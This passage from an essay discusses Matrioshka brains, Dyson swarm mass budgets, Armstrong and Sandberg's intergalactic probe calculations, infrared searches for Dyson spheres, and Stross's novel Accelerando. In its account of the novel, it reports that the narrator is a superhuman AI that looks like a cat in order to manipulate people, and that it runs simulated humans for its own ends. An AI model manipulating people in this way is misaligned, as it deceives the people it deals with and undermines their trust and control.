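A much lighter swarm would avoid most of the trouble. Armstrong and Sandberg got 3.9 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury over the whole sphere, and they noted that a thin film on struts would do. Drexler pointed out to Sandberg that a sheet of about 0.78 grams per square metre would hang in place, with the pressure of sunlight balancing the Sun's gravity. That figure is for a sheet that absorbs light, and a mirror can be twice as heavy because reflected light pushes twice as hard. A swarm of the absorbing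 sheets at Mercury's distance would weigh 3.3 × 10^19 kilograms, a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass. With half the rock wasted and nine-tenths of the power lost as heat, machines at 2,000 K could lift enough rock in about two and a half years. The objection therefore rules out the plan to use up Mercury in three decades, but not the swarm itself. Bradbury would have gained less from thin film, because most of the mass of his Matrioshka brain was in its cooling system.

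### From a computer to a launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted a swarm for power, so they did not need nested shells. Their design is a single layer of lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines to power the launch of replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would fire the probes straight at every reachable galaxy. In the main design, the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams, and most of the rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down. The following table shows how long a swarm would have to devote all its power to the launch.

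| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Launch time | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

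The paper's title comes from the fusion rocket, the slowest of the 30-gram cases. The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to the galaxies they reach late in their journey. The 500-tonne replicator follows a cautious design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit.

Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. Their fission rocket has to release 90 per cent of the energy in its fuel, and they cite current reactor designs that could pass 50 per cent. By their formula, a rocket at 50 per cent would weigh about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35, which would lengthen the launch to two days and hardly matter. Dust could be a much bigger problem, because the number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with the amount of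 dust. They assume that at 99 per cent of light speed a speck of about a billionth of a gram destroys a probe, and they send forty probes to each galaxy so that one arrives. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need some 7 × 10^14 probes each. They conceded that leaving our local group of galaxies would then become "problematic".

### Why go anywhere?

Bradbury doubted that colonisation was worth the trouble, because no signal travels faster than light and so he expected diminishing returns in thought. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so sending a question there and receiving the answer would take about eight and a half years. In that time, the first brain could perform nearly 3 × 10^50 operations by itself. A second brain would therefore be of little help to the first, even though it would double the total computing power.

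This argument is good if a civilisation wants to be one mind and think as well as it can. But it should not persuade anyone who, like Bostrom, judges outcomes by the number of lives, because the second brain holds another 10^25 people whether or not they can communicate with those in the first.

Bradbury cared about lives too, but mainly those of people already alive. In another message from the *SPACE* discussion, evidently his, he said he wanted to harvest the solar system as fast as possible because the computing power would "save" the greatest number of existing humans. Some combination of the inner planets and asteroids would be enough for that. His reason for speed is close to the person-affecting view that Bostrom examined, and it gives no reason to travel to other galaxies.

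Yet Bradbury also imagined galaxies full of Matrioshka brains, which is hard to reconcile with civilisations staying around their own stars. Perhaps many civilisations arise separately, or some leave for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as the death of their star.

Armstrong and Sandberg argued that any theory in which aliens stay at home works only if they all want the same thing, because a single dissenting group would be enough to start an expansion. Their examples include utilitarians who want to spread value, space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and people who want to escape from their rulers. The energy needed would not stop such a group. With a millionth of a swarm's power, it could launch the whole programme in 45 to 700 years, going by the times for 30-gram replicators.

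A government that controlled every launcher could stop such groups. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that it might send out "police probes" to prevent escapes, or seize the universe before some other civilisation did. These motives are more speculative than those of the dissenters, since a government that can prevent every launch has no escapes to police, and fear of distant rivals may not motivate everyone. They also concede that direct flights favour central control, because no galaxy would be more than a couple of steps from the original culture and values would have little time to drift.

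If Bradbury was right about colonisation, the Fermi paradox is fairly mild. Civilisations could be common and still escape our notice, each wrapped around its own star, like the ones that stay at home in Stross's novel. Armstrong and Sandberg make the paradox worse by counting the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. There are 2.6 million if the probes set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of it. If none came, either intelligent life is much rarer than the lack of any sign of it in our own galaxy suggests, or something stops it from reaching us every time. Armstrong and Sandberg allow that an early civilisation's probes may already be here and keeping quiet, an explanation that their argument barely affects.

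The size of the cosmic endowment also depends on whether civilisations expand. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a civilisation that never leaves the Sun could have about 5 × 10^32 lives of a century each before the Sun dies, some five billion years from now. Settling every reachable star would give it about 10^20 times as many stars. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach only 3 per cent of the galaxies that the fastest probes could. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that all of this may be ours if we are alone, and they end by citing "Astronomical Waste" on the duty to protect it.

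### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers can look for a swarm's waste heat without waiting for a message. Bradbury wrote two papers on this kind of search. In 2006 he and Milan Ćirković proposed that civilisations devoted to computing would move towards the outer parts of the galaxy, because computers run more efficiently in colder surroundings. By then he accepted that such civilisations might travel, though to find colder places rather than to multiply. In 2011, with Ćirković and Dvorsky, he argued for a "Dysonian" approach that looks for large structures and other traces of technology as well as for signals. Armstrong and Sandberg cite the 2011 paper and place their own work in the same tradition, which is a second documented instance of Bradbury's influence.

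The largest search of galaxies used data from the WISE satellite to look for mid-infrared heat from about 100,000 galaxies. Lacki (2016) reports in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* that the search found no galaxy in which every star had a Dyson sphere. The result is strongest for galaxies that turn 85 per cent of their starlight into mid-infrared heat, and weaker for those that turn a quarter or a half.

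Most such searches assume spheres at a few hundred kelvin. Lacki cites Bradbury for the idea that builders might prefer colder ones, and looked for the extreme case of a galaxy inside a screen of artificial dust only about a degree warmer than the cosmic microwave background. The Planck satellite's catalogue contained no such object, which rules out these screens around some three million galaxies like ours. Lacki concluded that galaxy-scale civilisations are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe.

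In 2024, Project Hephaistos searched for partly built Dyson spheres around individual stars, using combined data from the Gaia, 2MASS and WISE surveys. It screened some five million sources, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration. Seven candidates remained, and radio observations later suggested that dusty background galaxies explained at least three of them. None of these searches has confirmed a Dyson sphere.

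The results count most against visible expansion, and so against Bradbury's galaxies full of brains, at least if the brains are warm. The science writer Lee Billings suggested more broadly, as Centauri Dreams also describes, that we may see no galaxies dimming into the infrared because exponential growth in energy use never lasts. Cold brains could have escaped notice, because WISE only observed wavelengths up to 22 micrometres, where a body at about 130 K shines most strongly. A swarm at 20 or 30 K would glow much like the natural dust in galaxies, and one that shed its heat near 2.7 K, as Bradbury intended, would be even harder to pick out. A survey of distant galaxies would not detect a civilisation that built one brain and stayed at home, whatever the brain's temperature.

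## The Matrioshka brain in Charles Stross's Accelerando

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* imagines a civilisation of this kind, which built one enormous brain and never left it. Stross took the brain from Bradbury. *Matrioshka Brains* (motters, 2010), a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, linked to Bradbury's manuscript. In the discussion, Stross wrote that he had "shamelessly strip-mined Mr Bradbury's mountain of ideas for props", and called the Matrioshka brain probably the biggest borderline-plausible idea that had not caught on in science fiction.

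Matrioshka brains are props in *Accelerando*, and the plot comes from elsewhere. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* ranks Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity above every other influence on Stross's career. The Singularity is the point at which minds greater than ours start to change the world faster than people can follow. The blog essay *Accelerando II* credits Bradbury with the brains and traces other parts of the background to Freeman Dyson and Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use.

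Stross also owed something to the Extropians list. In another comment in the 2010 discussion, someone, probably Stross, recalls that members "chewed over" Jupiter brains there in the early 1990s, years before Bradbury's manuscript. The novel makes fun of the extropian scene. Its first hero, Manfred Macx, knows an "extropian" investor through a closed mailing list, and his daughter Amber later finds him "so extropian, it's embarrassing". In the acknowledgements to *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) thanks some twenty people who read drafts but does not mention Bradbury.

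The publication dates are consistent with Stross having drawn on Bradbury. Bradbury coined the name "Matrioshka brain" in 1999, and *Asimov's Science Fiction* published the nine stories that became the novel between June 2001 and December 2004. However, in May 2026 Stross wrote on Hacker News, as cstross, that he had written the first story, "Lobsters", in 1998. If he remembers correctly, he must have added its lines about the Matrioshka brain later.

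### Taking the solar system apart

In those lines, which the review *A Book* quotes, Macx complains that the solar system is "dumb all over". He wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars and turn them into Matrioshka brains. Decades later Amber describes the design, with inner shells close to the melting point of iron, about 1,800 K, and outer shells as cold as liquid nitrogen, about 77 K. Bradbury proposed an outermost shell near 2.7 K. Amber's warmer outer shell makes the machine several hundred times smaller, although light would still need about seven hours to cross a 77 K shell around the Sun.

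The demolition of Mercury closely follows Bradbury's proposal. In the 2040s robots cover the planet with solar cells and mass drivers, the launchers he had proposed, and within about ten years it is gone, although a later chapter has the work still going on in the 2070s. Ten years is much longer than Bradbury's 11 days but shorter than the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg later calculated. Stross also wrote that lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries, even with the Sun's whole output. He was roughly right, since pulling Jupiter apart takes more than 2 × 10^36 joules, which the Sun gives off in 170 years.

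Some of Stross's other figures are much looser. By the 2050s "a million billion" fist-sized computers orbit the Sun inside Mercury's old path. If each is ten centimetres across and they all fly at Mercury's distance, they catch one part in four billion of the sunlight. Yet the shells run at 10^42 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Bradbury's figure was 10^42 operations per second, so Stross's unfinished brain is a million times faster than Bradbury's complete one. Its speed is also about six times Wright's limit on erasures for a 300 K shell, so most of its computing would have to be reversible. Stross may have borrowed the number and changed the unit, or the match may be a coincidence.

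Stross was more cautious than Bostrom about how many people would fit. Amber quotes her father's "conservative estimate" that the solar system could hold a hundred billion times as many inhabitants as the Earth, all of them uploads (minds copied from brains into computers). With ten billion people on Earth, that makes 10^21, one ten-thousandth of the 10^25 that Bostrom's figures give for one star.

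### Why the minds stay at home

Amber and her crew travel as uploads, in a starship the size of a drinks can, to an alien device orbiting a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as a star. The device is a router in a network that transmits minds, and it sends copies of the crew to a Matrioshka brain half a light-hour across. The brain is 400 times as massive as the Earth, about the mass of all the Sun's planets together. It floats a third of a light year from a pair of stars, and Jupiter-sized lasers power it. The 2010 comment about Jupiter brains proposes a similar arrangement, with the computers some distance from the star and a plain Dyson sphere left behind to power them.

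Stross uses this brain to answer the Fermi paradox. One of the crew explains that its inhabitants are short of matter and of bandwidth, the capacity to send and receive data, and that anyone who moves away falls hopelessly behind on the news. Another adds that the builders became "too big and complex to go traveling" and then died out, as overspecialised species tend to. If every technological civilisation ends up making the most of its local computing power, none will ever visit us.

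Bradbury's case against colonisation supports part of this, though the extinction of the builders is Stross's addition. Bradbury also expected the slowness of light to keep a great mind near its star, but his argument was about delay rather than bandwidth. Delay is the harder limit, because a civilisation can build more lasers to send more data but can't make the data arrive sooner.

Faster thinking makes the delay feel longer. By the 2050s, some of the novel's uploads have experienced about a million years in roughly a decade. At that speed, the eight-and-a-half-year exchange with the nearest star would feel like 850,000 years, but even a signal crossing the alien brain would seem to take almost six years. A mind that fast could not usefully spread through the whole structure, so the brain would house many separate minds that wait years for replies from the far side. Moving to another star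 would greatly lengthen a delay they already face.

Readers have raised other objections. In the 2010 discussion, someone suggested sending "seeds" to other stars without expecting close contact. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* (2025), a LessWrong forum post that reprints long extracts from the novel, drew several more. One reader recalled that the reason for staying was economic, since trade inside the brain moves so fast that the economy that sent a probe would have changed a billion times over before the probe reached another star. The same reader thought markets could solve this, because a contract for a distant star's resources could pass through a long chain of buyers, each of whom would need to look only slightly ahead. The post's author asked why there were no pioneers who would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a crowded one.

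Bandwidth may explain why the largest minds stay put, but it doesn't explain why nobody else leaves. This is Armstrong and Sandberg's argument about dissenters, and the novel partly supports it. Its surviving humans are pioneers who settle around brown dwarfs because they gain little from the brain and lose little by leaving. The last chapter also mentions intelligences as large as galaxies, which must have spread somehow.

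### Who would live there?

When Amber's crew reach the alien brain, its builders are long gone and companies live there instead. These companies began as legal instruments, learned to reproduce, and now seize conscious visitors and spend them as money. Humans can't survive in most of the simulated worlds because the physics there does not support minds like ours.

Something similar happens in the solar system. Self-aware corporations push humanity aside in the 2050s, and nobody can take part in the more efficient economy that follows without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The machine descendants, whom people call the Vile Offspring, keep converting planets. The remaining humans flee to Saturn, where they live on continent-sized balloons and ban limited liability companies.

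Bostrom treated matter around a star as room for an enormous number of worthwhile lives. The novel fits this view at first. Early in the conversion, a million human civilisations flourish in a corner of the growing brain, and death is abolished. Things go wrong later, though not for lack of room. At first the shells have a gap that lets sunlight through to the inner planets. The builders lose very little light this way, because the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output. They have more to gain from the Earth's rock, which makes up half the mass of the four inner planets. Eventually the half-built brain darkens the sky, plants starve, and the Offspring start taking the Earth apart.

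This doesn't require anyone in the story to hate humans. Amber compares the companies to a new biosphere that reallocates whatever is scarce, and warns that "if you don't jump to get out of their way, they'll reallocate you". This is the best argument against reading Bostrom's estimate as a promise. The 10^25 is the number of minds that would fit, but competition could fill the space with whatever uses it most efficiently. The LessWrong post adds the economist Robin Hanson's worry that once all the matter has an owner, a population that keeps growing will end up living at subsistence level.

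Bostrom has good replies. He wrote about what a star could support if things went well. His idea of existential risk covers futures like the one Stross depicts, in which mindless companies inherit the solar system, even if some humans survive, and he puts safety before speed to avoid such futures. The novel is also no evidence that competition would end this way, because Stross chose the ending.

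They disagree more deeply if the successors are conscious and happy. Stross leaves it unclear whether the Vile Offspring have any experiences. If they do, and their lives are good, a utilitarian who only adds up well-being might have to count the conversion as a success even with the humans gone, but someone who cares what happens to existing people, as Bradbury did when he wanted computing power to save them, could not count it as one.

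Stross and Bostrom also disagree about what counts as survival. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Stross explained that the book's narrator is Aineko, a superhuman AI that looks like a pet cat because that makes people easier to manipulate. The humans in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. In 2026, writing as cstross, he said more bluntly that by the end "our entire species is extinct" and only simulations or memories remain. Bostrom counts simulated people as people, so he could consider those simulations survivors.

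### A dystopia that began as a plan

Many readers have found the novel hopeful. The LessWrong post calls it about as optimistic as a coherent story can be about a world with many competing powers and no friendly superintelligence in charge. Stross answered that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than that, and that most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter. In a Hacker News discussion started in May 2026, one reader said they had loved the futurism when young and realised only when they reread the book 15 or 20 years later that "the whole thing is a tragedy". Another recalled that Stross had repeatedly called it horror, "not a How-To".

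Stross has made the same complaint about science fiction in general. In November 2023 Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog, quoted him on rich technologists who had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Stross said that novelists are entertainers and choose a terrible invention because it makes a good setting. His 2025 reply on LessWrong went further, calling all thought about the Singularity a re-implementation of Christianity. He included the movements critics group as TESCREAL, among them extropianism, which gave him much of his material, and longtermism, which makes the most use of Bostrom's numbers. The comparison may explain why people find these ideas attractive, but it isn't evidence about whether a star could power 10^25 minds.

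Stross objects to who owns powerful machines rather than to the machines themselves. In what appears to be his own comment in the 2026 discussion, he says that he hates what technology has turned into and wants the future of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people in a society without money. He also describes himself as a sceptic, and in 2025 he was working on a novel with no Singularity and no uploading.

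Bradbury had seriously proposed dismantling Mercury to build a Matrioshka brain before Stross published any of the *Accelerando* stories, and he continued to present such projects as engineering after the novel appeared. He wrote a chapter on redesigning the solar system for *Year Million* (2008), an anthology of essays about the far future. Stross thanks its editor, Damien Broderick, for reading drafts of *Accelerando*.

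Other writers have since set stories in Matrioshka brains. In *Qubit Conflicts*, a story on the website of the writer Jetse de Vries, the inhabitants of one describe their own situation. Their predecessors wrote near-perfect software before the shell was finished, and the inhabitants regret "doing things right from the start". Although they have their sun's entire energy output, they are calling into space for an alien to keep them company.
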